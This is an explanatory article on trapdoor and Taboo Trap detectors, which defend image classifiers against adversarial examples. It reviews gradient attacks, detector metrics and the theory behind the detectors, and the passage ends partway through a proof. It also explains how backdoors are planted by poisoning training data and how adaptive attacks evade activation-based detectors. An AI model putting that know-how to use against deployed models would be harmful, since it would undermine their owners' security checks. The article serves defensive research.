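# Trapdoor and attractor defences against adversarial examples

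## Adversarial examples, detectors and backdoors

In a trapdoor defence, the owner of an image classifier deliberately trains a weakness into the model that is easier for attackers to reach than its existing weaknesses. The owner then flags any input that produces the pattern of activity associated with the planted weakness inside the network. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea and likened it to a honeypot, a decoy system that network defenders set up for intruders. Attractors, a later version, build the planted weakness directly into the gradients that attackers follow.

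An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. The change can be too small for a person to see. Researchers first showed the effect in deep networks in 2013, and no one has yet found a complete defence.

### One step along the gradient

A classifier takes an input, here an image written as a list of pixel brightnesses, and computes a score for each possible label. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, and the most probable label is the classifier's answer. The loss measures how wrong that answer is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the true label. It is near zero when that probability is close to one and grows as the probability falls.

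Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters to adjust them and reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input, which shows how fast the loss would rise if each pixel became brighter.

Two pixels are enough to show what follows. Suppose a model computes the score z = 4x₁ − 6x₂ + 0.5 and gives the label "cat" the probability 1/(1 + e^−z), with "dog" taking the rest. A picture of a cat has brightnesses 0.50 and 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score is 0.1, the probability of "cat" is 0.52 and the loss is 0.64. The gradient of the loss is about (−1.9, 2.8), so the loss rises if the first pixel darkens and the second brightens. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed keeping only the signs of these numbers and moving every pixel by the full amount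 allowed, ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

With ε at 8 of 255 brightness levels, or 0.031, the pixels become 0.469 and 0.431. The score drops to −0.21 and the probability of "cat" to 0.45, so the answer changes to "dog".

The model was already unsure about the toy picture. It is surer about real images, but these have far more pixels, and the small changes add up. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the step moves the score by εmn. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers. Even with weights a hundred times smaller than in the example, the same step would shift the score by nearly 5, enough to overturn an answer held with 99% probability. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. After one step with ε at 0.25, which visibly changes the image but leaves the digit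 readable, the error was 99%. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same quick step to work, and it mostly did on the networks they tried.

### The attacks, and what an attacker knows

The perturbation budget is the largest change an attacker may make, and it depends on how one measures change. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel; a budget of 8/255 in this measure is the commonest test. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, L1 adds up the absolute changes, and L0 counts the pixels that differ. Seven attacks recur in the work on trapdoors and attractors:

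- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, is the single step above. Its inventors built it for speed, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, and it does not look for the smallest change.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, starts at a random point near the image, takes many smaller steps and pulls the result back inside the budget after each one.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack, or CW, searches for the smallest change that works. It minimises the size of the change plus a constant times a loss, and finds the constant by binary search.
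- Elastic Net extends CW by measuring the change in L1 and L2 at once.
- DeepFool replaces the network near the image with a linear approximation and steps across the closest boundary between labels.
- BPDA, backward pass differentiable approximation, deals with a model component that has no usable gradient. It runs the component normally, then substitutes a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient.
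- SPSA, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, does without gradients: it nudges the input in random directions and compares the resulting losses.

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. A targeted attack aims for one chosen label, which in FGSM means subtracting the gradient of that label's loss. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so stopping only those is weaker evidence for a defence than stopping untargeted attacks too. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that papers proposing attacks therefore tend to report targeted results, while papers proposing defences tend to report untargeted ones. The trapdoor paper proposes a defence, but its main tests used targeted attacks because each trapdoor guards one label.

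An attacker with white-box access to a model can see its internal parameters, while one with black-box access sees only its outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines white-box more strictly, requiring access to the training data as well, and calls anything in between grey-box. Shan and colleagues assume an attacker who is grey-box by NIST's definition, seeing the trapdoored model and all its weights but neither the training data nor the detector.

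Black-box access is enough for many attacks. An attacker can send queries and estimate gradients from the answers, and recent methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. An attacker can also use transfer, which means computing adversarial examples on their own model and trying them on the target. This works because different models, even ones trained on different data, often make the same mistakes. In tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, an ordinary digit classifier mislabelled 89.4% of the FGSM examples made on it. A second classifier, trained to resist such examples, mislabelled only 19.6% of the same set. The ordinary classifier mislabelled 40.9% of the examples made on the resistant one.

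An attacker can know a model's parameters without knowing that it has a defence. An unaware attacker, which Shan and colleagues call a static adversary, treats the model as undefended. An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack around it. The standard approach against a detector is to write a new objective that falls only when the model mislabels the input and the detector classifies it as harmless, then run an ordinary attack such as PGD on that objective.

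Good adaptive tests take work to design. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had already undergone some adaptive test, and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the originally reported figure. One of their techniques is especially relevant to trapdoors because it gets past many detectors that rely on a network's inner activations, as the trapdoor detector does. The attacker picks a clean image of another class and alters the input until its activations at some inner layer match those of the clean image.

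### Training, hiding and detecting

Adversarial training makes the model more robust. Throughout training, the owner generates adversarial examples against the current model and teaches it their correct labels. This approach has lasted best, but it is only a partial defence. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, on the public ranking RobustBench at the 8/255 budget. Ten of these models, which *Auto-ART* (2026) selected to span the range, label between 43.21% and 70.69% of images correctly under attack. An ordinary CIFAR-10 model labels about 95% correctly without an attack. Robust training also usually reduces accuracy on clean images somewhat. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write that robustness to such small perturbations remains "largely unsolved to this day".

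Other defenders tried to take away the attacker's gradient by adding non-differentiable steps, randomness, or computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that seven of nine defences at one conference relied on this. The paper's attacks, which used BPDA and related methods, broke six of these completely and the seventh in part.

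They also listed signs that a defence is hiding its gradients rather than removing its weaknesses. These include single-step attacks beating multi-step ones, black-box attacks beating white-box ones, random guessing finding adversarial examples that gradient search missed, and attacks with an unlimited budget succeeding less than 100% of the time. The list is useful for judging trapdoors and attractors because both give the attacker usable gradients that lead somewhere the owner chose. Older work already counted networks whose gradients point the wrong way as a form of gradient hiding.

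Detection leaves the model's mistakes in place and tries to recognise the inputs that cause them. Trapdoors belong here.

### Reading a detector's numbers

A detector computes a suspicion score for each input and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so either rate alone is not very informative. The AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

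Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, attacked their own detector on CIFAR-10 with full knowledge of how it worked. The detector caught 39% of the adversarial examples at a false positive rate of 5%, and 22% at a rate of 1%. The AUC was 0.79, yet if a service received a million images, a thousand of them adversarial, the detector at the 5% setting would catch about 390 of the thousand and raise about 50,000 false alarms.

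An AUC can also fall below 0.5. In the same tests, a simple detector that ran a logistic regression on the classifier's internal activations scored 0.03 once the attack took it into account. The attack had made almost every adversarial image look more normal to the detector than the clean ones.

The overall attack success rate is the share of attempts that end with a wrong label and no alarm. If 97 of 100 attempts fool the classifier and 57% of those evade the detector, the rate is about 55%. A detector can look good on this measure merely because the attack was weak, so evaluations should also report how often the attack fools the classifier.

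### How detectors have fared

In the best-known warning about detectors, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten detectors they tested, which came from seven papers. Six performed much worse than first believed even when the attacker used a strong attack without knowing about the detector. Against adaptive white-box attacks, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

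One of the ten detectors added an extra "adversarial" label to the classifier and trained it on adversarial examples. On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of CW examples from an attacker unaware of the detector. An adaptive attack then succeeded every time, with only a 10% larger change to the image. Another detector was in effect checking the border pixels of MNIST digits, which are nearly always black and which typical attacks disturb. It found nothing on CIFAR-10, which has no such border. The one method that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* does not count as completely broken ran the network many times with random neurons switched off and measured how much the answers varied. Attacks on this method still made only invisible changes to CIFAR-10 images.

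Nine years on, detectors designed without adaptive attackers in mind do no better. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four common kinds on three image datasets, and about 97% or more of the adversarial examples got past each of them. Their own detector is a second network, trained on examples built to fool both it and the classifier. When the attack was limited in how much it could change each pixel, between 51% and 57% of the examples got past this detector. The progress is real but narrow, since about 95% got through under an L2 attack on two of the three datasets. Nearly all of the gain came from a form of adversarial training, because without the adaptive examples in training, the AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.82 to 0.01.

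Theory gives a reason to expect detection to be this hard. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to every change of size up to ε can be turned into a classifier robust to every change of size up to ε/2. Suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier returns its label. Otherwise, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of the image for one that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. The search always succeeds because the clean image is among those inputs. The label is correct because all of those inputs lie within ε of the clean image, and a robust detector never accepts a wrongly labelled input within that distance.

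This search would take far too long for a deep network, so the proof does not produce a usable classifier, but it can be used to check claims about detectors. If a detector is claimed to be robust on 90% of images at 8/255, that implies a classifier robust on 90% at 4/255, when the best known figure at the time, without extra training data, was about 79%. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any yet built.

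The theorem applies to detectors that withstand every possible change within the budget. Shan and colleagues did not claim this for their detector, and they state that their analysis does not prove attackers will always follow the trapdoor. Their defence relies on the narrower expectation that the searches attackers actually run will tend to end there. To build it, the owner needs a reliable way to put a weakness in a chosen place, and attackers had already developed one in the form of backdoors.

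### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone trains into a model so that it gives a label of their choosing whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, described the danger for companies that outsource the training of their models. Their street-sign classifier read stop signs as speed limits when a special sticker was on the sign. The backdoor could survive retraining for a different task, after which the trigger still cut accuracy by 25% on average.

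An attacker can plant a backdoor using ordinary training. They pick a random subset of the training images, paste the trigger onto each, and change the labels to the target. If the trigger is a sticker and the target is "speed limit", every sign given the sticker is labelled "speed limit", including stop signs. The attacker then mixes these images with the untouched ones and trains the model as usual. The model still learns to classify the clean images correctly, so its accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changes and a routine test shows nothing wrong. The altered images have only the trigger in common, so the easiest way for training to lower the loss on them is to tie the trigger directly to the target label, whatever else is in the picture.

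A backdoor creates a shortcut from almost any input to one label, which is useful to the attacker who planted it because nobody else knows the trigger. A trapdoor is the same kind of shortcut, but the model's owner plants it, hoping that attackers who have never seen the pattern will end up using it when they follow the gradient towards the label it protects.

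## How a trapdoor is planted and how the detector recognises it

The owner plants a trapdoor in almost exactly the same way as a backdoor. The owner then adds a new step, measuring how the network's neurons respond to the planted pattern and storing the result to compare with later inputs. Shan and colleagues first posted the method in April 2019 and had revised it five times by September 2020, shortly before presenting it at CCS, a computer security conference.

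### Blending the pattern into an image

A trapdoor has three ingredients. The pattern δ is a grid of colour values as large as the image, in practice random noise. The mask M marks the pixels that the pattern touches, and the mask ratio κ sets how strongly the pattern shows there. For every pixel and colour channel, the owner computes

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · δ

where x is the old value and m equals κ inside the marked area and 0 outside it. With m at 1 the pattern would replace the pixel completely. Shan and colleagues mostly used a ratio of 0.1. If a pixel has brightness 100 and the pattern has 255 at that spot, the new value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 255 = 115.5.

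The size of the change depends on the picture as well as the pattern. At a ratio of 0.1, the same pattern value raises a pixel of brightness 200 by 5.5 levels and a black pixel by 25.5, the largest change possible at that ratio. The result is so faint that Shan and colleagues raised the ratio to 1 in their illustrations to show readers where the pattern was.

To protect a single label, they used one 6 by 6 pixel square in the bottom right corner, which covers 3.5% of a 32 by 32 image. To protect every label at once, they gave each label its own five 3 by 3 squares at random positions and drew each square's brightness separately from a normal distribution. On 224 by 224 photographs of faces, these squares were 21 pixels wide, so they covered the same share of the picture. The patterns have to differ because the owner later recognises each trapdoor by the neurons it excites, and two trapdoors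 that excited the same neurons would be hard to tell apart.

The detector compares the neurons an incoming image excites with those the trapdoor squares excite. It does not search the image for the squares themselves, because attackers will rarely draw them. Shan and colleagues allowed their PGD attacks to change each pixel by at most 8 levels, while the trapdoor changes the pixel in the example above by 15.5, so an attacker within that limit could not copy the square at full strength even on purpose. The defence only needs the attacker's changes to excite roughly the same neurons as the square does.

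### Training the trapdoored model

For one protected label yₜ, training searches for the parameters that minimise

ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ · ℓ(yₜ, F(x + Δ))

over training images x whose true label y is not yₜ. Here F is the classifier, ℓ is the loss, and x + Δ stands for the image with the pattern blended in. The first term rewards the correct label on a clean image, and the second rewards the protected label whenever the pattern is present. The constant λ sets how much the second goal counts. When the owner protects all labels, the second term becomes a sum over every label except the true one, each with its own trapdoor:

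ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ · Σ ℓ(yₜ, F(x + Δₜ))

Shan and colleagues trained models for four tasks, using MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB (a German collection of photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign) and YouTube Face (pictures of 1,283 people). In practice, the owner blends patterns into randomly chosen images and adds the results to the training set, rather than making the 1,282 altered copies of every face that the sum would literally require.

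Shan and colleagues define the injection ratio as the number of trapdoored images divided by the number of clean ones. On the traffic signs, the model failed to learn the trapdoor at ratios below about 0.03 (roughly 1,060 trapdoored images beside 35,288 clean ones), and detection failed too. Higher ratios worked well. The paper gives conflicting ratios for the main experiments, which is a problem for anyone who wants to repeat them. The text gives 0.1 for three of the tasks and 0.01 for the faces, but a table of settings gives 0.5 for all four. For the traffic signs, a ratio of 0.1 means about 3,500 trapdoored images, and 0.5 means about 17,600. The paper also gives the mask ratio for the faces as both 0.1 and 0.2.

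After training, the owner checks the model's accuracy on clean images and the trapdoor success rate, which is the share of images carrying the pattern that the model assigns to the protected label. Clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point at most, and the trapdoor success rate was at least 97% for every label, even in the face model with its 1,283 trapdoors. Shan and colleagues attributed this to the many neurons in large networks that ordinary classification hardly uses. They suspected that some of the 1,283 trapdoors had begun to interfere with each other. They suggested searching for the clashing patterns and replacing them, but left this for later work.

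Planting a trapdoor adds little training time. The traffic-sign and face models needed 30 passes through the training data instead of 20, and the other two needed no extra passes. Adversarial training takes much more computation.

### The signature and the threshold

The owner now runs many images carrying the pattern through the finished model and writes down the activation vector of each, by default from the layer just before the softmax layer. In the MNIST model this layer has 512 neurons. The average of these vectors is the trapdoor's signature:

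S = average of g(x + Δ) over images x that the model does not already assign to yₜ

where g(x) is the activation vector of input x. Averaging removes most of what is peculiar to each picture and leaves what the pattern contributes to all of them. If a layer had only three neurons and two trapdoored images gave (0, 2, 5) and (0, 4, 3), their average would be (0, 3, 4).

To test an input, the detector computes the cosine similarity between the input's activation vector and the signature:

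cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the signature (0, 3, 4) has length 5. An input with activations (5, 1, 0) has length √26, and the products add up to 3, so the cosine is 3 / (5 × 5.10) = 0.12. A second input with activations (1, 3, 3) has length √19, and the products add up to 21, so the cosine is 21 / (5 × 4.36) = 0.96. The second input excites the same neurons as the trapdoor in nearly the same proportions.

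The score depends only on the proportions between the activations, so an input with activations (2, 6, 6) would also score 0.96, although every neuron is twice as active. Shan and colleagues note that other measures, such as straight-line distance, might work as well or better, and they did not look for the best one.

The detector flags an input if its similarity exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the owner computes the similarity for a set of clean images and takes the kth percentile, where 1 − k/100 is the false positive rate the owner can accept. For a rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th percentile, so 50 out of 1,000 clean images score above it. If the threshold in the three-neuron example were 0.80, the detector would pass the first input and flag the second.

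A trapdoor detector learns only from the owner's pattern and clean images, without any adversarial examples. Many other detectors learn from examples of attacks and work best on similar ones. The trapdoor detector depends heavily on attacks ending up near the pattern, because the test has no other way to detect them.

When all labels are protected, the model first classifies the input, and the detector then compares the input's activation vector with the signature for the predicted label only. Each input therefore needs one comparison, whether the model has ten trapdoors or 1,283. When only one label is protected, the model has no trapdoor for attacks aimed at other labels.

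False alarms probably fall most heavily on images that truly belong to a protected label. The model labels both a clean stop sign and a trapdoored picture "stop sign" because both activate neurons that the final layer ties to that label. Their activation vectors therefore overlap to some extent, and the test works only if the trapdoor pattern produces the label through a clearly different mix of neurons. Because of this overlap, it matters which clean images are used to set the threshold. Suppose a model has ten equally common labels, one of them protected, and the owner sets the threshold on a mixture of all ten. A false positive rate of 5% could then mean, at worst, that the detector rejects half of the images of the protected label and none of the others.

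### Which neurons the signature needs

The detector uses the layer before the softmax by default, but it can use others. Shan and colleagues computed signatures from each layer of the traffic-sign model and tested them against the CW attack. Every layer after the first two convolutional layers, which scan the image for small local features, gave a detection rate above 96% at a false positive rate of 5%.

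The first two layers did worse, probably because each of their neurons responds to only a small patch of the image, so a trapdoor covering 3.5% of the image changes few of them. The rest respond to whatever else is in the image. Averaging their responses over many images makes that part of the signature generic, and a clean input may match it as closely as an adversarial one does. Deeper neurons combine information from larger areas, so the trapdoor affects more of them.

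The owner also needs far fewer neurons than a single convolutional layer contains. About 900, picked at random from anywhere after the first two layers, kept detection above 96%, and the result also held on CIFAR-10. The trapdoor's effect is evidently spread widely through the network, which gives the owner many possible signatures for the same trapdoor. Shan and colleagues later varied the choice of neurons to counter attackers who know of the defence. The attacks in these tests took no account of the detector, however, so the results show only that 900 neurons are enough to detect attackers who do not try to evade it.

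### What the owner keeps secret

The attacker in the trapdoor paper has access to the whole model, but not to the training images or the detector. If either the trapdoor or the detector leaks, the owner can replace both. A new trapdoor requires retraining the model, but a new signature only requires measuring different neurons.

This arrangement suits a company whose service runs on a model that has become public, by choice or through theft, because the company can still check inputs to its own service. Someone who runs the model elsewhere gets the planted weakness without the detector, which leaves them worse off than with an ordinary model.

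Shan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of adaptive attacker. A "skilled adversary" knows that the model contains trapdoors and that the detector examines activations, but does not know the patterns. An "oracle adversary" also knows each pattern's shape, position and intensity. Anyone who has the weights, the pattern and a supply of ordinary images can compute the signature by averaging, as the owner does. Hiding the detector therefore helps little once the pattern is known, unless the owner has also chosen the neurons unpredictably.

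An earlier version of the paper, *Using Honeypots to Catch Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019), made a stronger claim. It assumed a "strong white box" attacker and did not list secret training data or a secret detector as conditions. It claimed that even attackers with full access to the model could not stop their algorithms from producing detectable examples. The 2020 version calls the same setting "basic white box" and adds both conditions. This weakens the claim considerably, and the defence should be judged by the later version.

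A defence can rely on secrets of this kind and still be credible. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a system should stay secure even if everything about it is public except a key, which its users can change. In a trapdoor defence, the pattern and the choice of neurons could serve as the key. The difficulty is that the attacker has a model that the owner trained to respond to that key.

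### The Taboo Trap

A few months before the first trapdoor paper, *The Taboo Trap* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) introduced a detector with an explicit key. The method narrows the network's ordinary behaviour so that an attack is more likely to fall outside it. Despite its name, it doesn't add an unusual behaviour to lure attackers, as a trapdoor does.

The owner starts with profiling: run the training images through the network and record, for each image and each layer, the largest activation. A chosen percentile of these maxima becomes the limit αₗ for layer l. The owner then retrains the network with an extra penalty in the loss:

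L = L₀ + λ · Σ f(Aₙ)

L₀ is the usual classification loss, Aₙ holds all the activations for image n, and the sum runs over the images in a training batch. The function f counts how many activations reach or exceed the limit for their layer. If a layer has a limit of 6 and an image produces activations of 2, 6.5 and 7 there, the layer adds 2 to the count.

As written, this penalty is a count, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and training cannot use it. The count stays the same when an activation falls slightly, say from 7 to 6.9. Shumailov and colleagues describe the training as reducing the values of the over-excited activations, which does supply a gradient. Whenever the loss stops falling, they raise λ, which they call the alarm rate, and lower the learning rate. They continue until no clean test image sets off the alarm. They also warn that starting from an already trained network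 can give a poor compromise between the penalty and accuracy.

Once the network is in use, the detector flags an input if any activation in any layer exceeds its limit. The printed rule has a small error, since it flags inputs with zero or more such activations, which means every input, but the description makes the intended rule clear. The check needs no second network and almost no computation. Shumailov and colleagues had cheap, battery-powered devices in mind, and wanted to stop crude attacks that could hit many such devices at once.

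They tested the small network LeNet5 on MNIST, and the compact M-CifarNet and the larger ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples that the detector caught, with the false positive rate below 1% throughout. ε is on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1.

| Attack | LeNet5 | M-CifarNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.04 | 27% | 6% | 16% |
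| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 88% | 64% | 92% |
| PGD, ε = 0.07 | 63% | 79% | 94% |
| DeepFool, 5 iterations | 14% | 3% | 5% |

The common budget of 8/255 is 0.031 on this scale, between the first two rows, where the detector misses most FGSM examples. The detector does well once the changes are large. DeepFool defeats it almost entirely, probably because that attack stops just past the nearest boundary between labels and doesn't need to push any neuron's activation very high. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that iterative attacks such as DeepFool can break the defence, and say they did not aim to catch them.

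On LeNet5, the Taboo Trap, which adds little computation, caught 99% of FGSM examples, about as many as MagNet and SafetyNet. But those examples used an ε of 0.8, enough to ruin most pictures. Against DeepFool, the Taboo Trap caught 14% of examples, MagNet caught all of them, and SafetyNet caught 82% or 92%, depending on its size. MagNet added 20% to the network's computation, and the two versions of SafetyNet added about 23 and 36 times the original amount.

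Even the best figures in the table are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do. Tramèr did not include the Taboo Trap or trapdoors among the 14 detectors he re-examined, but his method is easy to apply. He subtracts the share of attacks missed, the false positive rate and the ordinary error rate from 100%, which gives the robust accuracy the detector would have if the tested attack were the worst possible. For ResNet18 at ε = 0.1, the FGSM results give 8% missed, less than 1% false positives and 5% ordinary errors, which leaves at least 86%. By his theorem, that would imply a classifier robust on 86% of images at half the distance, about 13/255. The strongest classifier in his comparison reached only 44% at that distance. FGSM must therefore be far from the worst attack on this detector, as the DeepFool row already suggested.

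### Keys, and later versions

The Taboo Trap's key specifies which activations to restrict and to which ranges. Shumailov and colleagues consider an attacker who knows that a device uses the defence but does not know the key. They concede that a white-box attacker might work out the restrictions by feeding in various inputs, and they propose changing the key in response. A manufacturer could sell a home camera and an industrial camera with different keys, so adversarial examples developed on the first would not work on the second.

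They tried three keys on LeNet5. The first limited each layer's activations to that layer's profiled range. The second kept the first layer's activations between 0 and 1. The third allowed only activations in the ranges 0 to 1, 2 to 3 and 4 to 5, in all layers. All three caught at least 94% of FGSM examples at the large ε of 0.4. Against PGD, the first two caught 94% and 92%, but the third caught only 61%. None caught more than 12% of DeepFool examples.

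These tests used standard attacks that did not account for the limits. An attacker who knows the limits can add a penalty for exceeding them to the attack's objective, much as the owner did during training. The limits are also hard to hide from an attacker who has the weights, because training has pushed the activations of ordinary images below them. The attacker can run a few thousand ordinary images through the network and measure how high each layer's activations go. An adversarial example that stays within those ranges will not trigger the alarm, whatever the exact key is.

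*Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019), the next version of the idea, addressed attackers who do not have the target's weights. It replaced the profiled limits with a polynomial. The owner picks the coefficients and a threshold as the key, and training penalises any activation x for which the polynomial exceeds the threshold. Unlike the earlier penalty, this one adds up the excessive values themselves, so it has a usable gradient. The model the attacker worked from had the key 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6, and the target had 0.1x² − x + 2 < 3. For non-negative activations, these keys amount to ceilings of about 0.28 and 10.9. A second component, the guard, scales the network's channels by random constants drawn from the key, to make adversarial examples less likely to transfer.

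The detector again caught mainly large changes. On ResNet18 it flagged about 1% of transferred FGSM examples at ε = 0.02, 20% at 0.1 and 93% at 0.15. It caught more than 95% of CW examples, but those changed some pixels by a quarter of the brightness range or more. It caught about 0.3% of PGD examples, whose changes were much smaller. On MNIST it caught no FGSM or PGD examples. Shumailov and colleagues say they chose to report their worst-performing keys, so other keys may do better. The combined system reduced transfer somewhat. At ε = 0.02, the target ResNet18 labelled 59% of the FGSM examples correctly, compared with 50% for an unprotected pair of models.

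*Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection*, posted in February 2020, introduces a further version, the Certifiable Taboo Trap, which it describes as certain to detect adversarial inputs of particular L∞ sizes, provided that the training and test data follow the same distribution. The paper reports small false positive rates and minimal extra computation. A guarantee removes the usual doubt about whether anyone has tried a strong enough attack, but the best certified results elsewhere have been modest. Tramèr cites a certified detector from 2021 that was robust on 37% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. His theorem gives almost the same figure when applied to a certified classifier that was robust on 39% at 4/255.

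## Why attacks are expected to follow the trapdoor, and when they need not

Trapdoors come with no certified guarantee. Shan and colleagues expect attacks to end near the planted pattern because training has already lowered the function that a targeted attack minimises. They support this with two theorems and measurements on trained models. Zhang, Chang and Lee responded in *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors* (2020) with a model that meets every training goal of a trapdoor but gives attackers almost no guidance towards the planted pattern.

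### A dip in the loss

A targeted attack on the label yₜ searches for a small change ε that minimises ℓ(yₜ, F(x + ε)), the loss for that label. The owner's training objective includes the same loss with the trapdoor Δ in place of ε, and training lowers it for images of every other class. After training, almost any image x has a nearby point, x + Δ, where this loss is low. An attacker who follows the gradient could therefore reach that point without knowing Δ.

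Shan and colleagues draw this as a curve of the loss along a line through image space. The trapdoor adds a wide new dip to the curve, and an attack that starts beside the dip slides into it. They describe the curve as hypothesised, so it illustrates the idea and does not show measured losses.

A one-dimensional drawing also makes the dip look easier to reach than it may be. A 32 by 32 colour image can change in 3,072 independent directions, and an attacker who follows the gradient takes the steepest way down from the current image, which may not lead to the lowest point. The trapdoor catches them only if the slope into the dip extends to the clean image and is steeper there than the slopes towards the model's natural weaknesses.

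Natural weaknesses can compete strongly with the trapdoor. *Universal Soldier* (2023) looks for backdoors by searching for small changes that lead to each label. For a label with a backdoor, the search can build up either the natural features of the class or the planted pattern. In a simple test with a BadNets backdoor, it tended to find the planted pattern. However, *Universal Soldier* warns that on GTSRB traffic signs or larger datasets, natural features might lead to the label with changes of about the same size.

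A PGD attack with a budget of 8 levels also often cannot reach the bottom of the dip. At a mask ratio of 0.1, the pattern changes a pixel by more than 8 levels wherever their brightness differs by more than 80 levels. The largest change is 25.5 levels, and the attack can make only 31% of it. At a ratio of 0.2, it can make only 16% of the largest change.

The attacker can change far more pixels than the square covers, though. The 6 by 6 square touches 108 of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image, so its changes add up to at most 2,754 levels. Changing every number by 8 levels adds up to 24,576. Small changes all over the image may therefore excite the same neurons as the square, provided those neurons respond to them, and the detector could then recognise the result. CW and Elastic Net have no fixed limit per pixel, so they could make changes as large as the square's.

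How strongly the trapdoor steers a limited attack depends on how the model responds to a weak version of the pattern. The model is trained only on clean images and images with the pattern at its chosen ratio, so its response to anything in between depends on how it happens to generalise.

### What the theorems prove

Shan and colleagues call a trapdoor (μ, F, yₜ)-effective if, for every input x that the model does not already label yₜ,

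Pr(F(x + Δ) = yₜ) ≥ 1 − μ

where μ is small. An ordinary classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, so for one fixed image this probability could only be 0 or 1. It makes sense as a share of images, which is how the proofs use it. Similarly, an attack that turns x into A(x) = x + ε is (ν, F, yₜ)-effective if

Pr(F(A(x)) = yₜ ≠ F(x)) ≥ 1 − ν

Theorem 1 concerns an effective trapdoor and an attack whose results resemble it inside the network. Write g(x) for the activation vector, as before. If

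cos(g(A(x)), g(x + Δ)) ≥ σ, with σ close to 1,

then the attack is (μ, F, yₜ)-effective, which means it works at least as reliably as the trapdoor is guaranteed to. The trapdoor success rate of at least 97% gives a μ of 0.03, so attacks that resemble the trapdoor should succeed at least that often.

Theorem 2 allows for an attacker whose images differ from those the owner used for planting. It measures the difference by the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

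max over events C of |P₁(C) − P₂(C)| ≤ ρ

Suppose 60% of the owner's traffic signs and 50% of the attacker's were photographed in daylight, and the two sets are otherwise alike. The distance ρ between them is then 0.10. Under the theorem, which still requires the attack's features to resemble the trapdoor's, the attack is (μ + ρ, F, yₜ)-effective. If μ is 0.03, the attack succeeds on at least 87% of the attacker's images. This is because its probability of success is at least 0.97 on the owner's images, and moving to the attacker's images can lower the probability of any event by at most 0.10.

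The bound weakens quickly in practice. If the attacker's camera leaves a faint mark on every picture and the owner's pictures have no such mark, the probability that a picture carries the mark is 1 in the attacker's set and 0 in the owner's. The distance is then 1, and the theorem gives no guarantee, even if the trapdoor still works on the marked pictures.

Both theorems assume that an attack resembles the trapdoor and conclude that it succeeds. The detector depends on the converse, that successful attacks resemble the trapdoor, which neither theorem proves. Suppose 1,000 different perturbations within the budget would give an image the label yₜ, and 50 of them excite the trapdoor's neurons. An attacker who finds one of the other 950 gets the wrong label without triggering an alarm, which is consistent with both theorems because they cover only the 50.

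Shan and colleagues acknowledge this gap, calling the trapdoor a sufficient but not necessary condition for a successful attack. They rely on experiments to show that attacks do follow it, and from these they put the chance at 94% or more. They are less careful about Theorem 2, which they take to imply that planting with larger and more varied data makes an adversarial example more likely to fall into the trap. More varied data may well do so, but its only possible effect in the theorem is to reduce ρ, which raises the guaranteed success of attacks that already resemble the trapdoor.

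### From labels to gradients

The proof in the appendix does contain a claim about where attacks go. It starts from the fact that x + Δ gets the label yₜ for nearly all x. From this it infers that, for an attacker using gradients, the direction from x towards x + Δ becomes the "major gradient" for reaching yₜ. It writes the inference as

P[ ∂(ln g(x) − ln g(x + Δ)) / ∂x ≥ η ] ≥ 1 − μ

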